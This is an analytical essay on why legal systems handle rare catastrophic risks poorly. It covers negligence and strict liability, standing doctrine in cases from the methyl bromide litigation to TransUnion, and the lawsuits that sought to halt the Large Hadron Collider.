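# Why law struggles with unlikely catastrophes: standing, precaution and liability in nine cases

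## How law responds to harm, and why rare catastrophes fit badly

A catastrophic risk is a small chance of very large loss of life or property, such as a reactor accident, the escape of an engineered pathogen or the collapse of a banking system. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, add that the losses tend to include extreme outliers, so the worst event on record is a poor guide to the worst one possible. Legal systems developed around a different kind of harm, such as a cart running over a pedestrian or a factory fouling a neighbour's well, where a court decides afterwards who pays. The victim is known, the culprit is usually not hard to find, and the culprit or an insurer can pay the damages. Catastrophic risks lack most of these features, and lawyers and economists have argued for decades about how much that matters.

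A legal system has broadly four ways of dealing with dangerous conduct. The most familiar is a lawsuit under tort law, in which an injured person seeks damages (money) from whoever caused the injury. It works ex post, after the harm has occurred, though the prospect of paying may make people careful beforehand. A court can also issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, which can come ex ante, before anyone gets hurt. Regulation is mostly ex ante too, because a government agency licenses a plant or bans a substance without waiting for a victim to complain. Finally, a constitution or treaty may oblige the state to protect life, in which case someone can sue the state for doing too little.

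Courts have traditionally granted injunctions only when harm was imminent. In *The Bhopalization of American Tort Law*, a paper given at an engineering symposium in 1985, the lawyer Peter Huber recalls the English case of Fletcher v. Bealey (1885). A chemical manufacturer was piling waste on a river bank, and the owner of a paper plant downstream asked the court to stop it. Both sides agreed that the waste would do damage if it reached the water, but the court refused because nobody could show when that would happen, if ever. Many American courts did the same, reasoning that apparent threats often come to nothing and that postponing a lawsuit often makes it unnecessary.

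Damages follow one of two main rules. Under negligence, those who cause harm pay only if they failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability they pay even if they took it. The best-known account of what "reasonable" means comes from a barge, the *Anna C*, which lay at a Manhattan pier in January 1944 with a cargo of flour and nobody aboard. Her attendant had left at five the previous afternoon. Twenty-one hours later, after a tug's crew had shifted some lines, six barges drifted off together and a tanker's propeller tore a hole in the *Anna C*. Tugs with pumps came to help and could have kept her afloat, but there was no one on board to notice the leak. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge breaks away (P), the gravity of the injury if she does (L) and the burden of adequate precautions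 (B). Whoever omits a precaution is liable if

B < P × L.

Under that test, the owner should have kept someone aboard during daylight working hours, and it had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Hand put no figures into his formula and hardly needed to, because he could review about a dozen earlier decisions on absent attendants, the oldest from 1843, and the danger in a crowded wartime harbour was plain.

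Suppose a warehouse has a 1 in 100 chance of catching fire in any year, and a fire would destroy $500,000 of a neighbour's goods. In the Hand formula, P × L is then $5,000 a year. If an alarm that would prevent the loss costs $3,000 a year, an owner who goes without one is negligent. Going without an alarm that would only halve the danger is negligent only if it costs less than $2,500 a year. If the only precaution is a night watchman at $40,000 a year, an owner who doesn't hire one is not negligent and owes the neighbour nothing if there is a fire. Under strict liability the owner pays for the damage whether or not they were negligent, but will still buy the $3,000 alarm, since it saves $5,000 a year on average.

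The formula sets no minimum for P. A one-in-a-million annual chance of a fire destroying $5 billion of city property also comes to $5,000 a year, so in principle the ordinary law of negligence already covers catastrophes.

### Two plants with the same average

Suppose a million people live around each of two plants. One, the steady plant, kills one of its neighbours every year. The other, the quiet plant, has a one-in-a-million chance each year of an accident that would kill all of its neighbours. The US Department of Health and Human Services has used a value of $11.4 million for a statistical life, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Misperceiving the Mortality Reduction Benefits of COVID-19 Vaccines*. Suppose courts award that sum for each death, and each plant belongs to a firm worth $10 billion.

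| | Steady plant | Quiet plant |
|---|---|---|
| Average deaths per year | 1 | 1 |
| Each neighbour's chance of dying in a year | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Average loss per year | $11.4 million | $11.4 million |
| Chance of 50 years without a death | 0 | 99.995% |
| Claims in a year when people die | $11.4 million | $11.4 trillion |
| What the firm pays per year, on average | $11.4 million | $10,000 |

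An agency that simply multiplied the chance of a loss by its size would spend up to $11.4 million a year to make either plant safe. Lawsuits would have very different results for the two plants. Each year the steady plant causes a death that a family can sue over, and its record shows how often it kills. If the families can trace the deaths to the plant, its owner pays damages roughly equal to the harm it does to its neighbours and can compare that amount with the price of safer equipment.

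The quiet plant has hurt nobody, so nobody can claim damages for an injury, and most courts refuse to award money for exposure to risk alone. An injunction is hardly easier to get, because the chance of the accident over fifty years is about 1 in 20,000, and no judge following Fletcher v. Bealey would call such an accident imminent. The neighbours may not even get a hearing, since they need standing, a sufficient personal stake in the case.

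If the accident does happen, a negligence court has to estimate P, the probability of the accident, from a single event. Strict liability removes that task, but the firm may still be unable to pay. Claims on this scale do reach courts. Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, faced at least $40 trillion of potential claims in its bankruptcy, according to *Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*. A firm that owes more than it has is judgment-proof for the rest, meaning it cannot be made to pay it, so liability gives the firm less reason to prevent an accident in the first place. The quiet plant's owner has a one-in-a-million chance each year of losing at most $10 billion, which gives it a financial reason to spend up to $10,000 a year on prevention. It would therefore turn down a $20,000 safety valve that removed the danger altogether.

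Regulation suits a plant that has not yet had an accident better than lawsuits do, because an agency can act before anyone is harmed. The agency still needs a reason to look, however, and such a plant may not give it one. Schauer and Zeckhauser, comparing lawsuits with rule-making, observe that agencies increasingly write rules after notorious and often unrepresentative events. Constitutional and treaty duties can also apply before any harm occurs. Judges then have to decide how much remaining danger citizens must accept, and whether scientific doubt excuses delay, which the precautionary principle denies.

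### Why societies neglect rare disasters

Asteroid impacts are a real risk with the same profile as the quiet plant. In *The Big One*, Parson (2007) puts their expected toll at 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year, though nobody dies in an ordinary year. Almost all of the expected deaths come from the largest and rarest impacts. His essay reviews Richard Posner's book *Catastrophe*. Posner was then a federal appeals judge and had helped found the economic analysis of law.

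In his chapter *How to reduce the catastrophic risks* (2004), Posner wrote that law was "making little contribution to the control of catastrophic risks", partly because too few lawyers and judges are comfortable with science. He held up antitrust lawyers as a model. Few of them are economists, but they know some economics and work with people who know more, and together they run a sophisticated body of law tolerably well.

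Posner offers this as an insider's observation, with little evidence, and it explains only part of the problem. A judge with a doctorate in engineering might make a better estimate of P, but would still find no injured plaintiff before an accident at the plant and no defendant able to pay after one. Parson agreed with Posner that asteroids, accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism all deserve more effort, but thought that the case for each rested on its own ad hoc arguments and that Posner's general cost-benefit method did not hold up well.

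Posner also blamed public inattention, which he attributed partly to false alarms. Stone (2005), in *Anti-Prognostication*, repeats Posner's example of the astronomer Carl Sagan, who warned in 1991 that Gulf War oil fires could cause crop failures like those of 1816, the "year without a summer". The law professor Jonathan Wiener coined the term "tragedy of the uncommons" for the wider problem in a 2005 review of Posner's book, and later built a theory on it.

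*The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) contrasts rare catastrophes with the tragedy of the commons, in which people who share a pasture or a fishery each take too much and ruin it for all. Societies can learn to prevent the tragedy of the commons because they can see the damage building and have time to agree on rules. With a rare catastrophe, they can't learn from experience until it is too late. People judge dangers by the examples that come to mind, and they have none for such an event. Mass death also numbs people, so their concern doesn't grow with the number of victims. The penalties that might follow are too weak to deter. Wiener considers the inability to learn from experience the best argument for precaution, better than scientific uncertainty as such.

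Some evidence contradicts the psychological part of this theory, and Wiener himself had raised some of it in 2005. Paul Slovic, Elke Weber and other researchers found that people sometimes neglect routine dangers and exaggerate rare, dreaded ones. Wiener later answered that the public worries more than experts do about dangers it has vividly experienced, and less than experts do about those it has never experienced. That seems plausible, but it means we cannot assume that people are numb to every unlikely disaster. The argument from weak penalties is stronger, because even a perfectly rational owner of the quiet plant would refuse the safety valve. Wiener also warns reformers that a measure against one catastrophe can cause another. For example, an attempt to deflect an asteroid could break it into many smaller ones that are more likely to hit.

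Daniel Farber's *Uncertainty* (2012) makes uncertainty central, whereas Wiener plays it down. Farber borrows the economist Frank Knight's distinction between "risk", where people can quantify the odds, and "uncertainty", where they cannot. Hand's formula requires a probability, P, and for the gravest dangers there may be no defensible number.

The difficulty is greatest where losses have a fat tail, meaning that events become rarer only slowly as they become more extreme, rather than very quickly as on a bell curve. Suppose that accidents ten times as deadly are eight times rarer. Each tenfold step up in size then adds more to the average yearly loss than the step below it, and the total depends mostly on accidents that nobody has yet seen. If they are twelve times rarer, small accidents account for most of the loss. Six such steps lead from one death to a million, and at that size the chances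 of an accident under the two assumptions differ about elevenfold. Past accidents seldom show which assumption is right, because almost all of them were small. Farber also draws on the economist Martin Weitzman, who showed that even when the true tail is thin, people who have to estimate it from limited data may have to act as if it were fat.

Officials sometimes respond by leaving the danger out. Farber's example is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which refused to discuss terrorist attacks in its environmental impact statements because it could not quantify the risk. He proposes that decision-makers take the worst and the best outcomes plausible enough to consider and weight them by a number α between 0 and 1, which expresses how pessimistic they wish to be:

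α × worst case + (1 − α) × best case.

If one model predicts $10 billion of harm and another $1 billion, and nobody knows which to believe, an α of 0.7 gives a working figure of $7.3 billion. This method is attractive because politicians and the public can see the value judgment and argue about it. But somebody must still decide which worst cases are plausible enough to count, which is itself a judgment about probability. Wiener's review had already noted that the lower the probability one is willing to consider, the more catastrophes one can imagine.

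Good estimates would not end the neglect entirely. In *Underprotection of Unpredictable Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones*, Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton-Barratt (2017) compare situations much like the two plants. A statistical life is one that a decision puts at risk without anyone knowing whose it is. They argue that, for the same number of such lives, society usually takes more care when it can predict the yearly toll than when the deaths would probably never happen but would come all at once if they did. According to a summary by the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where Cotton-Barratt worked, they attribute this to low probabilities being hard to estimate and to decision-makers sometimes having rational incentives to play them down.

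Gillette and Krier (1990), two American law professors, described one such incentive much earlier in *Risk, Courts, and Agencies*. They imagine a manager with money for one of two projects. One is almost certain to raise profits by $1 million. The other would prevent a $100 million loss that has a 1 per cent chance of happening. The two are worth the same on average, but only the gain from the first will show up in the accounts, and the manager can never prove that the second prevented an accident. The manager has even less reason to choose prevention if the loss is far off. At 5 per cent interest, an expected loss of $1 million twenty years away counts for about $375,000 today, and the manager will probably have moved on before the twenty years are up.

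### Whether courts do too much or too little

Gillette and Krier gave that account in reply to critics who thought American courts were already far too hard on modern technology. Huber, the most forceful of these critics, distinguished "private" risks, such as those from cars and wood stoves, from "public" risks, such as those from vaccines, food additives and nuclear power stations. Public risks come from central or mass production, reach many people and are largely beyond the individual's understanding and control.

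In Huber's account, the old tort law handled only disputes between two identifiable parties, brought neither too early nor too late. From about 1960 courts dropped those limits. They accepted class actions with thousands of plaintiffs, and in litigation over the drug DES they made manufacturers pay according to market share when no one could tell whose pills had done the damage. Huber was sure that an American court of his own day would have granted the order that the paper plant's owner sought in 1885. He thought juries incapable of judging whether a vaccine was safer than the disease, and feared that lawsuits would drive out new products and leave people with older, more dangerous ones. He concluded that courts could handle private risks but expert agencies should manage public ones.

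Gillette and Krier answered by separating two kinds of bias. They granted for the sake of argument that process bias, which concerns how courts treat the claims they hear, favoured victims. Access bias concerns whether a claim reaches court at all. A harm spread over many people may affect each of them too little to justify a lawsuit. All of them would gain if one person sued and won, so each has reason to wait for somebody else to sue. Disease may appear decades after exposure, when the evidence has gone and the deadline for suing may have passed.

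Lawyers who take a share of the winnings only partly solve this problem. A lawyer who expects to spend $500,000 on a case and keep a quarter of the award will refuse it unless the expected recovery exceeds $2 million. With a one-in-ten chance of winning, the claims would have to be worth more than $20 million. Gillette and Krier concluded that generous treatment of plaintiffs in court might at most offset the cases that were never brought.

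They had no measurements to show that the two biases balance, and said only that the critics had failed to prove their case. Yet their argument grows stronger as the harm becomes rarer. Asbestos, DES, Agent Orange and the whooping cough vaccine, on which Huber relied, all produced a steady supply of people who said they had been injured. Without such claimants, juries have few chances to award too much. We can therefore infer little about the quiet plant from evidence that courts punished vaccine makers too severely.

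Gillette and Krier are closer to Huber than the rhetoric on both sides suggests when a firm cannot pay for the harm it might cause. They accept that regulation may work better in that case than the threat of damages, but they doubt whether agencies deserve the trust Huber placed in them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's silence about terrorism gives some support to that doubt.

Courts and agencies must answer four difficult questions to deal with a catastrophic risk. Who may sue while the harm is still only a chance? How likely must the harm be before a judge or an official has to act? What must a plaintiff or regulator prove about an event that has never happened? Who can pay if it does happen?

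## The methyl bromide case: who may sue over a small risk

Before an American federal court considers whether a defendant broke the law, the plaintiff has to show standing. Article III of the Constitution confines federal judges to "cases" and "controversies", and the Supreme Court set out what this requires in Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife (1992). The plaintiff must have an injury in fact, meaning a harm that is concrete, personal, and either actual or imminent. The defendant's conduct must have caused the injury, and a favourable ruling must be likely to redress it. An association can sue if at least one of its members could have sued alone.

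Judges give two main reasons for the rule. The first is that people with something to lose argue a case on real facts, whereas a court that answers hypothetical questions is only giving advice. The second is the separation of powers. Antonin Scalia argued in a 1983 essay, before he joined the Supreme Court, that courts exist to protect individuals and minorities from the majority, and that someone who complains only that an agency is neglecting the law shares that complaint with everybody and should take it to elected politicians. *Substance or Illusion* (Leiter 2009) points out that the requirement is fairly recent. Until about a century ago, judges asked mainly whether some law gave the plaintiff a right to sue. The Supreme Court introduced the injury-in-fact test in 1970, and many lawyers expected the decision to allow more people to sue.

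### One risk in two units

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests before planting. It also destroys stratospheric ozone, which absorbs ultraviolet radiation, so its use adds to skin cancer and cataracts. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting substances, required developed countries to stop producing and importing it by 2005, except for uses that the treaty's members agreed were critical. For 2005 they allowed the United States 8,942 metric tons, of which up to 7,659 could be new supply. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authorised the maximum. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group with about 490,000 members, objected that American companies already held large stocks and that the EPA should have subtracted them from the new supply.

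NRDC's expert estimated that the new supply would cause more than 10 deaths, 2,000 nonfatal skin cancers and 700 cases of cataract. The case went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that reviews many agency rules. In its first opinion, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (March 2006), the court doubted these numbers because the expert's model ran for 145 years, assumed exemptions until 2018, and might have counted victims outside the United States. Even if the numbers were right, the court found the risk trivial. It divided 10 deaths by 293 million Americans and by 145 years, which gave each person a 1 in 4.2 billion chance per year of dying from the new supply. It also quoted the pesticide industry's expert, who had calculated that NRDC's members, even if immortal, would wait about 12,000 years for the first death among them. The court dismissed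 the case.

A footnote mistakenly put the chance of nonfatal skin cancer at 1 in 21 million over the next 145 years. That figure is the chance per year, which comes from dividing 2,000 cases by 293 million people and by 145 years. Over the whole period, the chance is 2,000 in 293 million, or 1 in 146,500.

The judges withdrew this opinion five months later. The EPA's expert, who had built the model that both sides relied on, had told them that a yearly figure was not practical and that they should use a lifetime risk. The EPA put the lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer at 1 in 129,000, and the industry put it at 1 in 200,000. In the D.C. Circuit's second *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (August 2006), the judges held that either was enough for standing. The March figure, once corrected, lies between the two if the risk is added up over 145 years, and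 comes to about 1 in 283,000 over a 75-year life. The estimated danger had hardly changed, and the result depended on whether the risk was expressed per year or per lifetime.

Sturkie and Logan (2008), in *Further Developments in the D.C. Circuit's Article III Standing Analysis*, treat the two rulings as far apart, with a lifetime risk of 1 in 21 million too small for standing and one of 1 in 200,000 large enough. They are lawyers whose firm has represented industry in such cases, and they reasonably relied on the footnote. Correcting its error removes most of the gap between the two figures.

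The choice of group mattered as much as the choice of unit. The table uses the NRDC expert's figure of 2,000 nonfatal skin cancers throughout and changes only how they are counted.

| Whose risk | In one year | Over 145 years |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 1 in 21 million | 1 in 146,500 |
| 490,000 NRDC members | 0.023 cases (one every 43 years) | 3.3 cases |
| 293 million Americans | 14 cases | 2,000 cases |

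The 12,000-year wait applied only to deaths, which are much rarer than nonfatal cancers. Even for deaths it was too long, because the court counted the deaths expected in 100 years but spread them over 145. Correcting this inconsistency shortens the wait to about 8,700 years.

In August the judges inferred that two to four of NRDC's nearly half a million members would get cancer because of the rule. The EPA's figure implies 3.8 expected cases, and a 98 per cent chance of at least one. For a club with 1,000 members, the chance would have been less than 1 per cent. Yet each member of the club would have faced the same risk as each member of NRDC, and the legal test is whether one member could have sued alone. The court did not explain why the number of members should matter. It also declined to decide whether any increase in risk, however small, counts as an injury, a question on which other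 appeals courts disagreed.

NRDC still lost, and the EPA's rule stood. NRDC had relied on "decisions" in which the treaty's members agreed to take existing stocks into account. The judges held that these were political commitments between governments, which American courts could not enforce. They gave the example of a treaty with Germany and France to save fuel, followed by a meeting at which the three countries agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. That agreement, they reasoned, would not change American traffic law. If such agreements were law, an international body could in effect legislate for the United States without the Senate's consent, which would raise serious constitutional problems.

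### Tyres, forests, wiretaps and credit files

The August ruling built on Mountain States Legal Foundation v. Glickman (1996), in which people living near a national forest complained that a cut in logging would leave more fuel for a catastrophic wildfire. As Sturkie and Logan recount, the D.C. Circuit let them sue because "even a small probability" of such a drastic harm made the threat more than hypothetical. This reasoning suits catastrophic risk because it lets the size of the loss make up for a low probability, but later judges were much less willing to apply it.

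The consumer group Public Citizen, which had 130,000 members, brought the next test case. After a series of fatal blowouts, Congress had ordered regulators to require a warning light for underinflated tyres, and Public Citizen thought the resulting standard was too weak. In the D.C. Circuit's *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2007), Judge Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the group had to show both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial total risk, including that increase. He refused to treat the risk itself as the injury, because everyone receives "the same dose of risk". He also refused to add up the members' chances of harm, because he considered 130,000 remote claims no better than one.

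Public Citizen returned with a statistician's estimate that the weaker standard raised each member's lifetime risk of death by between 1.2 and 8.3 in 100,000 (1 in 83,000 to 1 in 12,000). These risks were larger than NRDC's, and they were risks of death rather than of a nonfatal cancer. But in *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2008), the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case because it found the statistics unreliable. The statistician had included recalled tyres, which often fail because of defects rather than low pressure. He had also counted the cars in which his preferred standard would trigger the warning sooner, but ignored the 39 per cent in which the warning would come later. These errors were serious, so the case doesn't prove that a sound estimate of 1 in 12,000 would have failed.

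In *Summers et al. v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that environmental groups could not challenge a rule letting the Forest Service sell timber from small plots without public notice or comment. The groups had already settled their dispute over the one sale that clearly affected a member. Justice Stephen Breyer argued in dissent that the rule would cover "many thousands" of plots, as quoted in Legal Planet's *New Standing Decision* (2009), and that with so many members and plots, somebody was bound to be affected. Justice Scalia replied for the majority that relying on such a statistical probability would "make a mockery of our prior cases", according to the ABA Journal's *Scalia Rejects Standing Based on Affidavit of Frequent Forest Visitor*.

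Scalia's answer weakens the inference about two to four unnamed NRDC members, though it need not overturn the result. A forest group can wait for a timber sale and then find a member who walks at that site. Nobody can ever identify a member whose cancer came from methyl bromide, because doctors can't tell which cancers it caused. But every member is exposed to the risk, so NRDC could name any one of them. It would then have to argue that a 1 in 129,000 risk is an imminent injury to that person, without relying on the combined risk to its other half million members.

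In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court made it harder to show that a threatened injury is "imminent" by requiring it to be "certainly impending". Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups had asked for an injunction against a surveillance law that they believed would expose their calls abroad. They had already spent money on keeping their conversations secret, but the majority held that people cannot create standing by paying to avoid a hypothetical harm. NRDC had met the same objection in March 2006, when it argued that its members now needed more protection from the sun.

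In its fifth footnote, the *Clapper* majority acknowledged that a "substantial risk" of harm has sometimes been enough for standing. Sand argues in *Standing Uncertainty* that judges should read this phrase as a test of expected value, the probability of a loss multiplied by its size (P × L in the Hand formula). A small chance of an enormous loss could then qualify.

In 2021 Kavanaugh, by then on the U.S. Supreme Court, distinguished claims for damages from claims for injunctions in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*. The credit bureau TransUnion had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It had not sent the files of 6,332 of them to any lender or other business. The majority held that these people could not claim damages for the risk that TransUnion might have sent their files. Kavanaugh's example, described in the National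 Law Review, was of a woman driving home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver. If she arrives safely, she has no injury for which a court could compensate her. A person who seeks an injunction to prevent a harm may still sue over a risk if it is "sufficiently imminent and substantial".

In 2026 that division still governs federal suits. A neighbour of the quiet plant, for instance, cannot get damages in federal court before the accident. If she asks for an injunction instead, the doctrine supports ruling either way on her standing. Her one-in-a-million yearly chance of dying comes to about 1 in 13,000 over 75 years, ten times the cancer risk that the D.C. Circuit accepted as enough for standing in August 2006. Under *Mountain States*, the scale of the disaster also helps her. But the accident is not "certainly impending", and a judge who requires that will dismiss her suit.

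### Is a minimum risk worth requiring?

Kavanaugh's opinion in the 2007 tyre case contains the fullest defence of a threshold. He argued that almost every regulation raises somebody's risk a little, or lowers it less than it might have. If a slight risk were enough to sue, "virtually any citizen" could challenge virtually any rule, and judges would supervise the whole executive branch. Congress can already question officials and cut their budgets, and people hurt in accidents can sue the manufacturer afterwards.

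Leiter thinks the threshold is a poor way to protect the separation of powers. The March opinion lists her among NRDC's lawyers, so she is not neutral, but her arguments don't depend on that case. Courts have long heard plaintiffs with very little at stake, including one who objected to a poll tax of $1.50, and she asks why a small chance of cancer should count for less. She also notes that courts increasingly compensate lost chances. If a doctor's missed diagnosis deprives a patient of a 40 per cent chance of survival, the family may recover 40 per cent of the damages. The comparison is imperfect, because that patient has died, while most of NRDC's members will never be ill.

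Leiter's argument about numbers is stronger. Suppose that an electricity company cheats every customer of one cent a year and also pollutes the water, giving each customer a one-in-a-million chance of a disease that costs $10,000 to cure. The average loss is a cent in both cases, but nobody loses more than a cent to the fraud, while a few people lose $10,000 to the pollution. A judge who considers only the individual probability will miss this. Leiter overstates the point when she says that the threshold takes no account of how bad the harm is. The judges in *Mountain States* considered severity, and even in March 2006 the court conceded that it might matter. But the court then applied the same division to deaths, cancers and cataracts, without giving the deaths extra weight.

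Agencies also make policy in small steps. The EPA's 2005 exemption covered a single year, and by the time of the first ruling it had issued another for 2006. A court could find each year's risk too small to review and never consider the total. Whoever brings the case must also bear the cost of proving the risk. Public Citizen's second attempt ran to more than 200 pages and cost over $50,000, according to one of its lawyers. Courts have sometimes demanded figures from regulators too, as in the MetLife case, but regulators have their own statisticians.

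The March opinion contains an example that undermines the threshold. The judges quoted a colleague on another court who had warned that, if remote risks counted, anyone could sue NASA for failing to stop meteorites. Parson's estimate of 1,000 to 10,000 asteroid deaths a year implies a lifetime risk between 1 in 90,000 and 1 in 9,000 for each person on Earth. That is greater than the risk of nonfatal cancer that the same judges accepted in August. The imagined lawsuit is absurd for reasons unrelated to the size of the risk, because NASA does not cause meteorites and the plaintiff has not named any law that NASA is breaking. Judges can dismiss it on those grounds without setting a minimum risk.

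Leiter relies on this kind of filter. A plaintiff needs a statute that allows the suit, and must then show that the agency acted unlawfully or unreasonably. NRDC's defeat on the merits supports her, since the judges rejected its claim by interpreting the treaty, which is ordinary work for a court. They had run into difficulty only when they tried to calculate cancer risks. But in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024), the Supreme Court abolished one of her filters, Chevron deference, the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now have more power over agencies in the cases they hear, so Kavanaugh's worry about who gets into court has more force than it had in 2009.

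Leiter's argument is still the stronger one for catastrophic risks. Kavanaugh could tell motorists to sue after a crash because carmakers can usually pay for one, but the owner of the quiet plant could pay less than a thousandth of the claims against it. His other answer, that Congress will keep watch, is least convincing for the disasters that Wiener thinks people neglect because they have never experienced one. Leiter accepts that there must be some limit on who may sue, since judges cannot review every risk of snakebite or lightning. She would let Congress set it, for example by allowing only people who live within a certain distance of a smokestack to sue over its emissions. Under the D.C. Circuit's approach, even a clearly written statute cannot let people sue if judges consider their risk too small.

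### When everyone is a victim, or nobody has been born

The Supreme Court has held that people can sue over a concrete harm even when many others share it. In Federal Election Commission v. Akins (1998), it allowed voters to sue over information that a lobbying group had not disclosed. The Court has not gone as far as Scalia's 1983 argument, which suggests that harms shared by everyone should be left to politics. Scalia accepted that thousands of victims of one accident could all sue, since each has a separate injury, such as a burnt arm or leg. He objected to complaints in which nothing distinguishes one person's injury from another's.

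An accident that might kill everyone does not fit neatly into these categories. Each death would be a personal injury, but beforehand there is only a risk, which everybody shares equally. Judge David Sentelle, who sat on the tyre case, doubted that a group could ever sue over an increase in risk no different from the general public's. On his view, a factory that endangers one town is easier to challenge than an activity that endangers the planet. An appeals court later ruled that opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, who feared for the whole Earth, lacked standing.

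In Massachusetts v. EPA (2007), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that a state could challenge the EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from cars, even though climate change affects everyone. But Massachusetts owned coastal land that the rising sea had already begun to cover, and the majority gave states "special solicitude". As Leiter observes, the opinion does not extend the same treatment to individuals who face only a future harm. Such individuals also cannot point to existing damage, as Massachusetts could.

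Standing is even harder to establish for people who do not yet exist. The model in the methyl bromide case ran to about 2150, and nearly all the cancers in its last decades would be in people born after the judges ruled. NRDC could not count them as members, so it had to rely on the risk to people alive in 2006. This approach works when a danger threatens both groups, but not when the harm begins in 150 years, because no living person will suffer it and *Clapper* requires an imminent injury. Damages would not help either, since the victims cannot collect them and the company may no longer exist when the harm occurs. Only an injunction would help, and the law would have to allow someone alive to seek it.

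Courts elsewhere have granted standing more readily. In Oposa v. Factoran (1993), the Philippine Supreme Court let a group of children challenge logging licences on behalf of themselves and unborn generations. But the children had their own interest in the forests, so the case did not test whether someone could sue on behalf of unborn generations alone.

Many legal academics want the law to do more to protect future generations. *Protecting Future Generations* (2021), by Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter, surveyed 516 law professors in the English-speaking world. On average, the professors wanted people living a hundred or more years from now to have over three times as much legal protection as they thought such people currently had. This was roughly as much as they thought the present generation has. About 72 per cent thought legal mechanisms were among the most predictable and feasible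 ways of influencing the long-term future. Respondents also tended to think there was a plausible legal basis for giving future generations standing in at least some cases.

These are opinions about what the law could and should do, and professors with an interest in the subject may have been more likely to answer. A plausible basis is also a low standard. An American judge who agreed with the professors would still have to find an imminent injury to a plaintiff who does not exist, and the Supreme Court has been moving away from such findings since 2009.

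## The Large Hadron Collider lawsuits: asking a court to stop an experiment

The judges in the methyl bromide case could at least start from a model that both sides used, but the people who sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) feared an event that nobody had ever observed and that would have killed everyone. The LHC is a ring of magnets 27 kilometres round, buried under the border between France and Switzerland. CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, built it to collide two beams of protons at up to seven times the energy of the next most powerful collider. Physicists used it to discover the Higgs boson in 2012.

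The plaintiffs described several ways in which such collisions might destroy the Earth. In the best known, the collider makes a microscopic black hole that stays inside the planet and slowly consumes it. In another, it makes a strangelet, a speck of an unusual form of matter that converts everything it touches until the Earth is a dense ball about 100 metres across. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) gives the fullest account of the dispute. Johnson, an American law professor, doubted that any court would reach the merits, so he worked out how one might.

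### The case for safety

Physicists changed their main argument for the safety of colliders twice in nine years. In 1999 the reviewers of an older collider, on Long Island, called a machine powerful enough to make a dangerous black hole "a pipe dream". In 2001 other physicists calculated that if space has hidden extra dimensions, the LHC might make a black hole every second. CERN's reviewers accepted this in 2003 but replied that such black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which Stephen Hawking predicted in 1974 but nobody has observed coming from a black hole. In 2004 William Unruh, whose work had helped establish that prediction, wrote with a colleague that it "remains an open question" whether real black holes radiate.

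Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, five physicists attached to CERN's theory division, relied mainly on evidence from cosmic rays in their *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008). These fast particles from space have been striking the Earth for billions of years, and if such collisions could destroy the planet, they would have done so long ago. Physicists at KIT, a German university, estimate that nature has already caused as many collisions on Earth alone as about a million LHC experiments would.

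The cosmic-ray argument has a gap. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is standing still, so any black hole it made would fly through the Earth and into space. In the LHC two beams meet head on, and a black hole might move slowly enough for the Earth to trap it. Steven Giddings of the University of California and Michelangelo Mangano of CERN tried to close this gap in a 2008 paper. They calculated that in a universe of seven dimensions a trapped black hole would need at least six billion years to threaten the Earth, by which time the sun will probably have swallowed the planet. With five dimensions the minimum fell to 300,000 years, which they thought too short to be reassuring. So they looked for white dwarfs, collapsed stars dense enough to stop a black hole made by a cosmic ray, and found eight with a suitable mass, age and magnetic field. Because those stars still exist, Giddings and Mangano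 concluded that the LHC posed no risk "of any significance whatsoever".

Otto Rössler, a German chaos theorist, had calculated that the world might end a little over five years after the first collisions at full energy. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga objected more carefully, arguing that some very small black holes might pass through a white dwarf, so the eight stars could not exclude every danger. He suggested raising the collider's energy in steps. Giddings and Mangano answered another of his arguments but not that one. The LHC has run close to full energy since 2015, which refutes Rössler's forecast but is not evidence against a process that takes 300,000 years.

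### How the suits ended

CERN's treaties with Switzerland and France give it immunity from their courts. It must offer a way to settle private disputes, such as arbitration, but it may choose which. A Swiss court dismissed a suit in 2008 because of this immunity. The European Court of Human Rights was asked to halt the collider the same year and refused in a short email that gave no reasons.

Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued without a lawyer in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii. They named CERN and the American agencies that had helped to pay for the collider, and relied on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires a federal agency to publish an environmental impact statement before any "major Federal action" that significantly affects the environment. Judge Helen Gillmor ruled in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), a week after an electrical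 fault had wrecked part of the machine. She found that the United States had contributed $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, or about 9 per cent, and was only a non-voting observer on CERN's council. Earlier courts had found 10 per cent too little to make a project a major federal action. She therefore concluded that the collider was not one and that she had no jurisdiction. She also rejected a claim based on European documents about the precautionary principle, because they are not American law. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but that it belonged in politics.

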